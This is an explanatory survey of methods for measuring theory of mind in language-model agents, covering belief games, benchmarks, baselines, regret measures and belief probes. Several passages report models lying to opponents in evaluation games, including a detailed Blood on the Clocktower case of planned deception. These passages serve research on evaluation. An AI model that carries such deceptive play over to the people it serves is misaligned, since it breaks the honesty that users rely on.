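### A game of asking, telling and passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 language models and ten people on this kind of decision in a text game. The tested player, A, is on a team with B, against C and D. A reads a description of who put which object into which container and who left the room. A then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before that player answers, A can ask any player about a container, tell any player about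 one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

Suppose B has to answer. Telling B deducts half a point, but gains a whole point if B is wrong about the container. A therefore scores half a point less than it could if it passes when B is wrong or tells B when B is already right, so it has no reason to prefer one mistake to the other, unlike the agent with the tool. If B is wrong in half the cases, always telling and always passing both average 0.5 points, and perfect play averages 0.75.

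Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios and gave each model ten versions of each, with different objects and containers. The scenarios form four tasks, and a player who always gives the same answer scores 50% on each task. The table shows average scores, in percent, for seven of the more capable models when they had to choose immediately, without written reasoning. The last column shows their scores when a list of what each player knew or believed replaced the story.

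| What A has to tell apart | Story | Beliefs listed |
|---|---|---|
| B knows the contents, or B has a false belief | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| B has a true belief, or B has a false belief | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| A knows the contents, or A may be out of date | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| The information would help a teammate, or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |

The large difference between the top two rows probably comes from a shortcut. In the top row, B is still in the room when B knows the contents and has left when B's belief is false, so the rule "tell B if B has left" gets every case right. In the row below, B has left in both cases and only the correctness of B's belief differs, so the same rule scores 50%. Six of the seven models scored between 53% and 63% in that row, while GPT-5.2-chat scored 98.3% in both rows. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 saw an orange go into a bag while B was watching. B left and nobody touched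 the bag, but the model still told B about the orange, which lost it half a point.

The shortcut may also explain why GPT-4o scored 90% on the task where it can be used, even though Ackerman concludes that, without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 do no better than chance on any of the tasks.

When the models could reason in writing first, the best of them were nearly perfect on all four tasks. The largest improvement was in holding back unnecessary messages. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that B had seen the orange go in, so it passed instead of sending a message.

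Ackerman asked six of the seven models directly about B's beliefs, again without reasoning. They correctly named the object that a mistaken B believed was in the container 99.7% of the time, and judged whether B knew the contents for certain with 95.0% accuracy. Listing the beliefs for the models also brought their choices close to perfect on the two tasks about B. So these models understood the game and could report the beliefs, but they often failed to use them when they had to work them out from the story and act in one step. The seven weakest models, however, averaged only 50.2% on the task with true and false beliefs even with the beliefs listed, which suggests that they couldn't turn a belief into the right action.

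In the third row, A has to answer without knowing what the box holds, because A saw an apple go in and then left the other players alone with it. Ackerman counts asking B as correct and passing as wrong. But asking guarantees only half a point, while passing earns a full point if the apple is still there. Asking is therefore better only if the contents are more likely than not to have changed. The rules don't give that probability, so a model that passes may be making a reasonable bet. The direct questions are better evidence of a real weakness because they involve no bet. The six models were right only 61.5% of the time when asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, and three of them scored between 50% and 53%.

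The best decision can also depend on what an opponent believes. If C has to answer and is right about the container, A can give up half a point to tell a lie that may leave the other team a whole point worse off. If C is already wrong, the lie wastes the half point. Models lied more often after reasoning and were better at choosing when to lie. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman suggests may be because of character training. A model that doesn't lie may still know exactly what its opponent believes, so deception is a poor measure of theory of mind in models trained to be honest.

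### From a belief to a prediction

To see that silence will cost its partner a trip, an agent has to predict where the partner will go. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this step with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

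- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues used language models to write 3,600 candidate stories and kept those that three human annotators all judged valid. The annotators also confirmed that the other action, such as reporting the mould, would be likely if the person *did* know. The right prediction therefore depends on what Mary believes, even though the can is the same in both cases.

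The table gives the accuracy of five of the 21 models, in percent. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

All three questions test literal theory of mind, but only the awareness question mentions what Mary knows, and accuracy drops sharply when the model has to consider her knowledge without being prompted. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and gave the same answer.

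The main character is unaware in every story, so there are no matched pairs, and a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Scores above 95% are therefore less impressive than they look. The very low scores on the judgment question are more informative, because a model that is right 15% of the time is consistently judging Mary by facts she didn't have rather than guessing. Some of this may come from the word "reasonable", which can refer to the choice given what Mary knew or to buying mouldy chips in general. The false-belief test had a similar ambiguity.

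These models date from 2024 and 2025, but not all newer ones do better. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 891 of the *SimpleToM* questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, which had to answer with only an option's label, got 49.7% right.

Gu and colleagues found that reminding a model of its own answer about Mary's awareness raised accuracy on behaviour questions from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On judgment questions, Claude rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect on either model.

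*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's unawareness 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model a solved question from a similar story raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the example didn't teach it to reason from beliefs in general. The scores also depend on the set-up. Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% on judgment for the same model, about twice Saxena and colleagues' baseline of 26.2%.

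### Noticing that a belief matters

A reminder informs the model that Mary is unaware and also draws attention to the fact that her awareness matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mind Your Theory* that an agent first has to decide whether to think about another mind at all, and how many levels of nested beliefs to consider, before it can infer what the other believes. It can go wrong by ignoring a mind that matters, considering one that doesn't, or drawing the wrong conclusion about the right one. According to Wagner and colleagues, benchmarks mostly test for wrong conclusions, because their questions make it obvious that someone's belief is at issue.

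The definition of a belief-critical point makes the two steps easy to separate. First, the agent with the tool works out whether its partner's knowledge matters by comparing the best action for an informed partner with the best action for an uninformed one. It can do this before it knows which kind of partner it has. The second step, finding out which kind it has, is worth the effort only if the two actions differ. Wagner and colleagues point out that thinking about other minds takes time and energy, and that people often cooperate well by following shared norms instead. Thinking too deeply can also do harm, for example by making someone suspect a cooperative partner of bad intentions.

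To support their claim about benchmarks, Wagner and colleagues took questions from two sets of stories, HiToM and FANToM, and asked models what order of belief each question required. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, GPT-4o-mini did well, and GPT-3.5 struggled. This is good evidence that the questions reveal the first step, at least to the better models, but it doesn't show that models fail at this step when nothing reveals it.

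An experiment by Chung and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They tested Jev, a model that picks one of the options it is offered and gives a probability for each. On 200 behaviour questions from *SimpleToM*, they added either just the awareness question, or the question together with an answer:

| Added to the behaviour question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, unanswered | 80.5% |
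| The awareness question with Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The awareness question with the opposite answer | 75.5% |

The unanswered question gave Jev no new information about the character, but it produced 15.5 of the 23.5 points gained. Even with the opposite answer, Jev did better than with no reminder. Much of its original failure therefore came from not considering awareness. Chung and colleagues got the same 88.5% by inserting "no" every time, so the remaining 8 points are not good evidence that Jev was inferring what each character knew. With matched pairs, that fixed answer would have been wrong in half of the cases. For three of the four other models of this kind, adding the unanswered question lowered average accuracy across *SimpleToM* and a second benchmark.

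### Requests that rest on a mistake

An assistant faces the same two steps when a user asks for something because of a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *SynchToM*) calls this a belief–reality mismatch. In its main example, a program stops with an error because it can't find a package. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is actually installed, but in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. An agent that follows the request will reinstall the package without fixing the error.

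Ruan and colleagues looked for such cases in SWE-Chat, a collection of real interactions between users and agents. They judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted to it in only 19.1% of these cases. An incomplete instruction need not come from a false belief, since users also leave out things they know. The 19.1% also excludes agents that only asked for clarification, although asking is often the best choice when an agent can't tell what the user believes and a question takes little time or effort.

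A controlled test used 390 cases from software engineering, education, cultural knowledge and personal preferences, each with a user whose request rests on a mistaken belief. In one condition, a model received separate requests to infer the user's belief, infer the user's background, and help the user. It couldn't see its earlier inferences when it answered the request for help. In the other condition, the model received a single request to infer the belief and background and use them in its solution. A different model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored the solutions against a checklist for each case, and its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample.

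The single request led to better solutions in most comparisons. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13.0 points on average and Qwen3.8-27B gained 11.6. The models had the same facts about the user in both conditions, so they struggled partly because they didn't consider the user's belief unless prompted. The longer instructions could also have helped by making the models think more. But in the earlier version of the study, giving three models the belief and background of a *different* user made their solutions worse, so the content of the belief matters as well as the extra text.

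In one of the earlier cases, a cook tried to make Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube, and asked for help when it wouldn't dissolve. InternLM, a small open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 gave a better solution by explaining that the paste is a dipping sauce.

Because every user in the test is mistaken, an agent that distrusts all requests could do well. A matched case would keep the program, the error and the request the same, but the user would already know about the two environments and want a fresh copy of the package anyway. In that case, the agent should just reinstall it.

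## Scoring task outcomes against baselines

The most direct way to score an agent is by its results, but in the calendar example A can get all three colleagues into one meeting without tracking what C believes. It might pick 16:00 at random, or routinely forward every message to everyone. C might also make up for A's silence by writing to confirm the time before leaving.

A can also know exactly what C believes and still fail. It might pick a slot that doesn't work for B (a planning error), send the right message to the wrong person (an execution error), run out of messages, or reach its limit on generated text. The score alone doesn't show why A failed, so researchers compare it with the scores of players whose methods or knowledge they control.

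### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | How it plays | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Picks any allowed action by chance | Whether luck could explain the score |
| A script that ignores others | Follows a fixed rule, such as "always tell" | Whether a habit could explain it |
| A counting learner | Predicts the next move from past moves | Whether spotting patterns in behaviour could explain it |
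| The same agent, given others' true beliefs | Only has to use the beliefs | How much of a failure comes from planning, execution or budget |
| People | Play the same task under the same rules | Whether the task is reasonable, and how the agent compares with ordinary players |

An agent has to beat the best script. In the example of the moved tool, tossing a coin averages −1.75, always telling averages −1 and perfect tracking averages −0.5. An agent that averages −0.9 scores well above the coin, but it gains only a fifth of the half point that separates perfect tracking from always telling. Suppose the same agent averages −0.6 when the designer tells it what its partner knows. It is still 0.1 points short of perfect tracking, and that shortfall must come from planning or execution. The other 0.3 points of its original 0.4-point shortfall come from failing to work out what the partner knows,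 or from not considering it.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used several of these baselines in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each of 50 rounds, the seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's score is the reverse. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin averages zero against any opponent, because nobody can predict the coin. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider against a program that models how other players learn. Both averages are below the coin-toss baseline, evidently because the program was predicting the model's moves.

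A smaller version, Qwen2.5-7B, at first averaged −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider. Training on recommended moves raised these scores to +2.3 and −1.2, which is about what choosing moves by coin flip would score. Over the 20 matches played, a coin-flip player's average would fall between −3.1 and +3.1 about 95% of the time. The training may have made the model harder to predict rather than better at reading its opponent. Another version, trained to write out its prediction as well as its move, also scored better in play. But on six recorded matches, its forecasts of the opponent had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant forecast of 50%.

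A different trained model scored +38.3 points as seeker against an opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. Random play can't explain that score, but a simple learner could achieve it just by noting what the opponent does after each win and each loss. Against the program that models other players, the trained model scored only +1.0 as seeker and +0.5 as hider, and it lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles.

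The comparison with supplied beliefs was the most informative about GPT-5.4 itself. When Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent expected it to do, its choice matched the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36 without this information. Flipping a coin would match about 27. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's own estimates of the opponent's expectations were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. It could therefore use a correct belief but had trouble inferring one from the history of play. However, the 54 decisions come from only six matches.

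### Prediction loss and regret

To compare what an agent predicts with what it does, Riemer and colleagues defined a measure for each and a third that connects them. Literal loss compares the partner's actual actions *a* with the agent's predictions *â* over *T* rounds:

*L*(literal) = *D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

Here *D* measures distance, and φ sets the level at which the researcher describes the actions, either as they are or as something more abstract, such as goals or beliefs. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

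Functional regret is the reward that the agent missed by not playing the best policy against this particular partner:

Δ(functional) = Σ (*r*\*_t − *r*_t), summed over rounds 1 to *T*

In this formula, *r*_t is the agent's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*_t is the reward of the best policy. The third measure, Δ(ToM), is the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the agent's predictions. If Δ(functional) is much larger than Δ(ToM), the agent made useful predictions but didn't act on them.

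Calculating regret requires knowing the best policy, which is possible in small games but rarely in complex ones. Riemer and colleagues suggest using total reward when the best policy isn't known. Total reward ranks agents with the same partner in the same order as regret would, but it doesn't show how far the top agent is from the best policy.

### One hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors

In their main example, the opponent repeats one move for 100 rounds. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best policy earns 100 points. Even a perfect reasoner has to guess in the first round, so it averages 99 points, or 0.01 per round less than the best policy.

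Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of these moves but fell 0.971 points short of a win per round, finishing with about 3 points out of 100. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have fallen only 0.048 short per round and finished with about 95. The 0.048 follows from the 3.2% of moves it predicted wrongly. A best reply to the wrong move ties or loses, which is 1 or 2 points short of a win, or 1.5 on average, and 3.2% × 1.5 = 0.048. All the published figures for this game fit the same rule, so here Δ(ToM) is prediction accuracy converted to points.

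| Player | Moves predicted | Lost per round | Lost if it acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The simple learner has two parts. One chooses moves by trying each and tracking the rewards, without being told the scoring rules, and it lost 0.083 per round. The other predicts what the opponent will do by counting its past moves. Neither part represents a mind, so this game doesn't require theory of mind in the sense of attributing beliefs. That makes Llama-2's result worse, because the list of past moves contained everything it needed.

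An agent that still chooses all three moves equally often after its opponent has made the same move fifty times gives up almost every available point. One objection is that the models were playing sensibly, because this is the equilibrium strategy for the game and gives an opponent nothing to exploit. Riemer and colleagues reply that an equilibrium protects against the worst possible opponent, while in practice an agent meets particular people and programs, many of which play badly. Their reply is convincing for an opponent this predictable.

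It is less clear that the failure concerns other minds. The researchers also told Llama-3 70B the opponent's next move, leaving it nothing to infer. It still lost 0.238 points per round, compared with 0.444 when it had to work out the move itself, so about half of the original loss came from choosing bad replies to known moves. A reminder to maximize its reward reduced the loss to 0.153, which is still more than the simple learner's. Choosing bad replies is a weakness in planning, and a score for theory of mind shouldn't include it.

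Llama-2 and Mixtral date from 2023, and newer models play this kind of game much better. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model matched the simple learner against one-move opponents, but against an opponent that reacted to its moves it lost 0.906 points per round, while the simple learner lost 0.224. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a harder version. Each model played 20 matches of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs. Some programs chose 90% of their moves by a rule based on the previous moves, and others looked for sequences in the player's moves and countered them.

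The human baseline came from 411 people who played against the same programs in an earlier experiment. The strongest models won more often than the people did and coped with more complex opponents. Wang and colleagues also searched automatically for short programs that predict each player's choices. The best one for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people. The researchers caution that such a program can fit the choices without matching the process that produced them.

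We therefore can't infer how current models play from Llama-2's near-random play. Wang and colleagues compared choices and win rates rather than stated predictions, so their results don't show whether current models' play agrees with the models' predictions. A model that beats people may still be relying on patterns in past moves, since a player who tracks those patterns can exploit all 15 programs.

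### How much a task rewards adapting to the partner

A task can't reveal whether an agent adapts to its partner if one way of playing works with everybody. Riemer and colleagues measure this by drawing two partners at random from those that the task allows. They take the best policy for the first partner, play it against the second, and average the regret per round:

E[Δ(functional)(*s*, π′\*, π″, *T*) / *T*]

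Here *s* is the starting state, π′\* is the best policy against the first partner, and π″ is the second partner's policy. Take Rock, Paper, Scissors against opponents who each always play one move. If the first opponent always plays rock, the best policy is to play paper. Paper beats a second rock player, so it falls 0 points short of the best reply. It ties with a paper player and falls 1 point short, and it loses to a scissors player and falls 2 points short. The value is the average, 1.0 point per round, which is the same as the regret of random play.

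The measure can overstate the benefit of adapting, because it uses a policy made for one partner rather than the policy that does best on average across all partners. In the tool example, the agent does best by telling an uninformed partner and staying silent with an informed one. Staying silent with an uninformed partner loses 4 points, and telling an informed one loses 1. If half of all partners are uninformed, the measure gives 1.25 points. But an agent that always tells loses only 0.5 on average, so adapting can add at most 0.5 to the best fixed policy. A designer should report both numbers.

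A high value also doesn't mean that a task requires reasoning about a partner's beliefs. Rock, Paper, Scissors scores well on this measure, but a program can solve it by counting moves. A task rules out such solutions only if the partner's past behaviour doesn't reveal what it will do next. In the tool example, the agent could get a new partner each time, and could work out what that partner knows only from what the partner has seen.

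### Winning because an opponent fails

When language models play one another, nobody knows the best policy, and researchers usually report win rates or ratings calculated from them. Wang, Thöni, Kempinski and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe the largest such competition, with 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 games. The agents played four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops between battlefields.
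- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three players talk and then choose whether to cooperate with each of the others.
- In Codenames, one teammate gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on a board it refers to.
- In Secret Mafia, two hidden mafia members try to outlast four other players.

These games seem to require thinking about other players, but the results also depend on who makes an illegal move. The table covers the final stage of the competition.

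| Game | Games played | Games with an error | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The system changes it to "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | One retry, then a forfeit |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | A correction or a retry, then a forfeit |

In Secret Mafia, the top agent in the division for small models played 130 games, and only one was free of errors. The agent made errors in 4 games and its opponents made them in 129. An opponent's forfeit ended 61 games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, before much deduction could happen. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats this ranking as a measure of surviving other agents' failures. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, the top three small-model agents made no errors in 446 games, and their opponents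 made only six.

The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that produces nonsense there is counted as having cooperated. This hides the agent's failures and makes it look trusting.

Roles affect the results too. Mafia members know who their allies are, and agents generally won more often in that role. One team reported that its agent won 88–96% of games as mafia but initially only 16% as a villager. An agent that wins 90% of games as mafia and 16% in other roles would win 41% overall with the normal mix of roles, but 53% if it played mafia half the time. A fair comparison therefore requires a separate win rate for each role.

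*MINDGAMES* proposes that a competition's ranking mostly reflects robustness to opponents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length. These thresholds come from four games, so they are a rule of thumb. The organizers also released a fixed set of reliable opponents and a schedule that balances roles, so later agents can play under the same conditions.

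Even a clean ranking doesn't show how the winner plays. One entry in Colonel Blotto was a network with 6.8 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model, and it won 78.4% of its games. Language models helped train it but were not used during play.

### Empty answers recorded as strategy

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar problem in their own data and withdrew several conclusions. They had run 1,855 games between seven models and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (small units of text). Models that reason at length often reached the limit before answering, and the software then filled in a default move without reporting an error.

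In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the default move for an empty answer was to defect. Kimi K2 Thinking gave an empty answer in 78% of its turns, so it appeared to defect constantly against cooperative opponents and beat them. The first version of the paper credited it with "strategic defection timing". The same kind of failure looked like trust in *MINDGAMES* and like cunning here only because the two systems used different defaults. In an auction, the default was the theoretically optimal bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

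These empty answers also distorted the scores of models that had answered properly. In a bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims to challenge. Kimi K2 played default moves in 99.5% of its turns and GPT-5-mini in 86%. Easy wins against these two raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, losses to models that defected by default lowered ratings by 116 to 144 points. The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at judging a partner's confidence. With only valid answers, four models remained and the correlation was −0.36, with a margin of error from −0.96 to +0.85, which is too wide to show whether the two skills are related.

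The theoretical baseline was also wrong. The first version reported that bluffing settled near an equilibrium rate of 0.34, but that figure came from a version of the game with different payoffs. In the game the models played, players at equilibrium bluff two-thirds of the time when their number is 3 or lower. The default moves were never bluffs, so they had pulled the average bluffing rate down towards the incorrect 0.34.

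Each model's average bluffing rate was a strong baseline. It predicted the model's choices in held-out games at least as well as any of the equilibrium models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. These averages ranged from 11% to 73%, but much of the difference may reflect a general willingness to bluff rather than a response to the opponent. Bluffing rates can also depend on wording. When the researchers described the same game in more formal terms, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%.

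### How many games a ranking needs

Most of these ratings use the Elo scale from chess or a similar one, on which the gap between two players gives an expected win rate. A gap of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting such a gap between two models takes at least 356 games. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detection gives a similar figure, about 380. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 10 to 18 games of each type per pair of models, so they make no claims about which model in a pair is better.

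Large gaps in skill can be detected with far fewer games. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) reports 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia. The evil players know one another and have a leader, the Demon, who kills someone each night. The good players don't know who is on which side and vote each day on whom to execute. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between them. A dozen games can be enough to detect a gap that large, because a given one of two equal players would win at least 11 of 12 games only about once in 300 tries.

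The ranking therefore supports the claim that models improved greatly at this game during 2026, but it doesn't identify which skill improved. A team of copies of one model may also be unusually easy to coordinate, since each player can predict what a teammate will do from what it would do itself. The results may therefore not carry over to teams of different models or teams that include people.

Splitting results by side helps explain why one model outperforms another. Blanco (2026), summarising Patel's results in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports that OpenAI's models owe their lead to playing good, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that they are almost level with Anthropic's when they have to lie. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, publishes win rates for each side. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, were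 rated 1747 and 1743, with margins of error of about 100 points on 34 and 26 matches, so the ratings do not establish which is stronger. Despite their similar ratings, Kimi won 76% of games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%.

Some individual games give better evidence of reasoning about beliefs than the ratings do. In one that Patel describes, GPT-6 Astra played evil, and its Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power would keep working after death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. It reasoned that the Undertaker, another good role, might then learn the teammate's true identity and confirm the Demon's story. The good players executed the teammate, the Undertaker confirmed that it had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player and won. The plan depended on correctly predicting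 what the Undertaker would learn and what everyone would conclude from it. But Patel chose this game because it was impressive, so it shows that the model can plan this way, not how often it does.

Other designs don't need opponents. In Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, from November 2026, an agent with a hidden motive interacts with several others in a simulation. One of the others represents a user, who tells an AI assistant what happened and asks for help working out the motive. The designers set the motive in advance, so they know the right answer, and an opponent's mistakes can't raise the assistant's score. But the assistant only has to infer the motive, not act on it.

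## Asking the agent what others believe

A researcher can use a belief probe, which is a direct question to A, to find out whether A realises that C still expects to meet at 14:00. The result depends on what A has worked out about C, but also on whether the question is really about C's belief, when the researcher asks it, what form the answer has to take, and how the researcher scores an answer such as "C doesn't know".

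### Hidden facts and beliefs about them

Game researchers often use "belief" to mean a probability estimate of anything hidden. For example, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) asked language models to infer an opponent's secret card, an opponent's strategy, and which player doesn't know a word that all the others know. A model can often infer these facts about the players without considering what anyone believes.

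A question about another player's beliefs is more informative when that player could be wrong about the answer. A poker player who holds a king knows it, so "What does she hold?" and "What does she think she holds?" have the same answer. A correct answer to the second question therefore doesn't show that the agent considered her beliefs. "What does she think her opponent holds?" is a better probe because she may be mistaken.

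In *MafiaScope*, Karpov (2026) asked both kinds of question in 32 games of Mafia, each played by seven copies of a DeepSeek chat model, two of them as mafia. After every public message, each living player privately guessed the others' roles, ranked its suspects, and predicted whether each of the others trusted or suspected it. The game software stores the roles, so it can mark the role guesses. The predictions have no such answer key, because nobody assigned the players their opinions, so Karpov marked each prediction against what the other player reported at the same moment. If Casey privately reported that Logan was probably mafia, Logan was right to predict Casey's suspicion. This score compares two self-reports, and either could be unreliable.

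The agents were mediocre at both guessing roles and predicting other players' attitudes. When innocent players committed to a guess about a role, they were right 58.4% of the time by round 2, compared with 45.1% by chance. Predictions of attitudes were right 54.7% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 44.7%. The advantage in predicting attitudes depends on how confident Casey must be before Karpov counts it as suspicion. The agents beat the baseline by 10 percentage points with a cut-off of 50% confidence, but fell 8 points below it with a cut-off of 70%.

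At every cut-off, the agents predicted suspicion more often than it occurred. The ratio of predicted to actual suspicion was 1.53, and it was higher for innocent players (1.84) than for mafia members (1.08). An earlier version of the question had included the sentence "if you suspect someone, they may sense it", which could have led the agents to predict suspicion. Karpov therefore ran five games with the sentence and five without it. The ratio was 1.58 with the sentence and 1.48 without it, so the wording was not the main cause.

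### When to ask, and whom

A probe after an action is poor evidence of the belief behind that action. In the day votes of these games, innocent players voted for the top suspect in their latest ranking 64.9% of the time when Karpov used rankings from before the vote, and 95.1% of the time with rankings from after it. By then an agent's own vote is part of its record, so naming the same player again is the consistent answer.

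Asking an agent a question before it acts can change what it does. In the tests of Jev, just adding a question about a character's awareness improved its predictions of behaviour. Karpov avoids this by questioning a copy of the agent. The software duplicates the agent's message history, adds the question, records the answer and discards the copy, so the agent playing the game never sees the question. This added 631 model calls per game to the 27 used for moves.

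The copy's answer is still a separate sample from a model that answers partly at random. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports that repeating a question to the same frozen state in *MafiaScope* changed the answer 34.8% of the time. That makes another of Karpov's findings hard to interpret. An agent's top suspect changed between consecutive probes 48.7% of the time, and about half of these changes went back to someone it had suspected before. Some of this may be agents reconsidering the evidence, but random variation would look much the same. Although the answers never enter the game, Karpov inserts some of an agent's earlier answers into later questions, which may anchor the agent to its first guess.

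Joshi instead asked the model for a belief and a move in the same response. The model played a chess variant in which each side has one royal piece, at first the king, and wins by capturing the other side's. From its fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal. Both answers come from the same call, so there is no separate copy of the model that might think differently. However, asking for a belief may influence the move.

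A cheaper method is to show the model isolated positions instead of having it play whole games. Joshi found that this overstated in-game performance by 28.4 points for one model configuration and 41.2 for another. These figures are easy to misread, because they don't concern the accuracy of the beliefs. They measure how often the model returned a valid move together with a valid set of probabilities:

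| Configuration | Isolated positions | Real games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.3% | 60.9% | 28.4 points |
| Second configuration | 53.6% | 12.4% | 41.2 points |

The length of the games explains part of the drop. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usable answers fell from 85.6% in its first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess, which has no hidden royal piece, they fell from 85.8% to 65.7%, so about half of the decline would have happened without anything hidden to track. A researcher who plans to use belief probes in long tasks needs to test them in long tasks, if only to find out how many answers will be missing.

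### Beliefs that someone used to hold

A question can also be about a past belief. For example, to understand why C booked a room for 14:00, A needs to know what C believed at the time, even if C has since heard the news.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests this with DToM-Track, a set of 5,794 multiple-choice questions about conversations between two characters. In one conversation, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that same-day booking is possible. In turn 4, Alex learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believed before turn 4, what Alex believes now, and when the belief changed. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

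| Model | Earlier belief | Present belief | Time of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Mistral Large | 40.0% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 30.0% | 64.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 57.9% | 47.2% |
| Average | 27.7% | 63.9% | 67.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first column to recency bias, meaning that the newest information crowds out what came before. The scores of the two smallest Llama models support this. A model that had simply forgotten the earlier belief would score about 25%, but these scored 12% and 16%, so something drew them to a wrong option. That option was most likely the new belief, which is among the choices in Alex's case. Counting how often the models chose it would show whether this is right.

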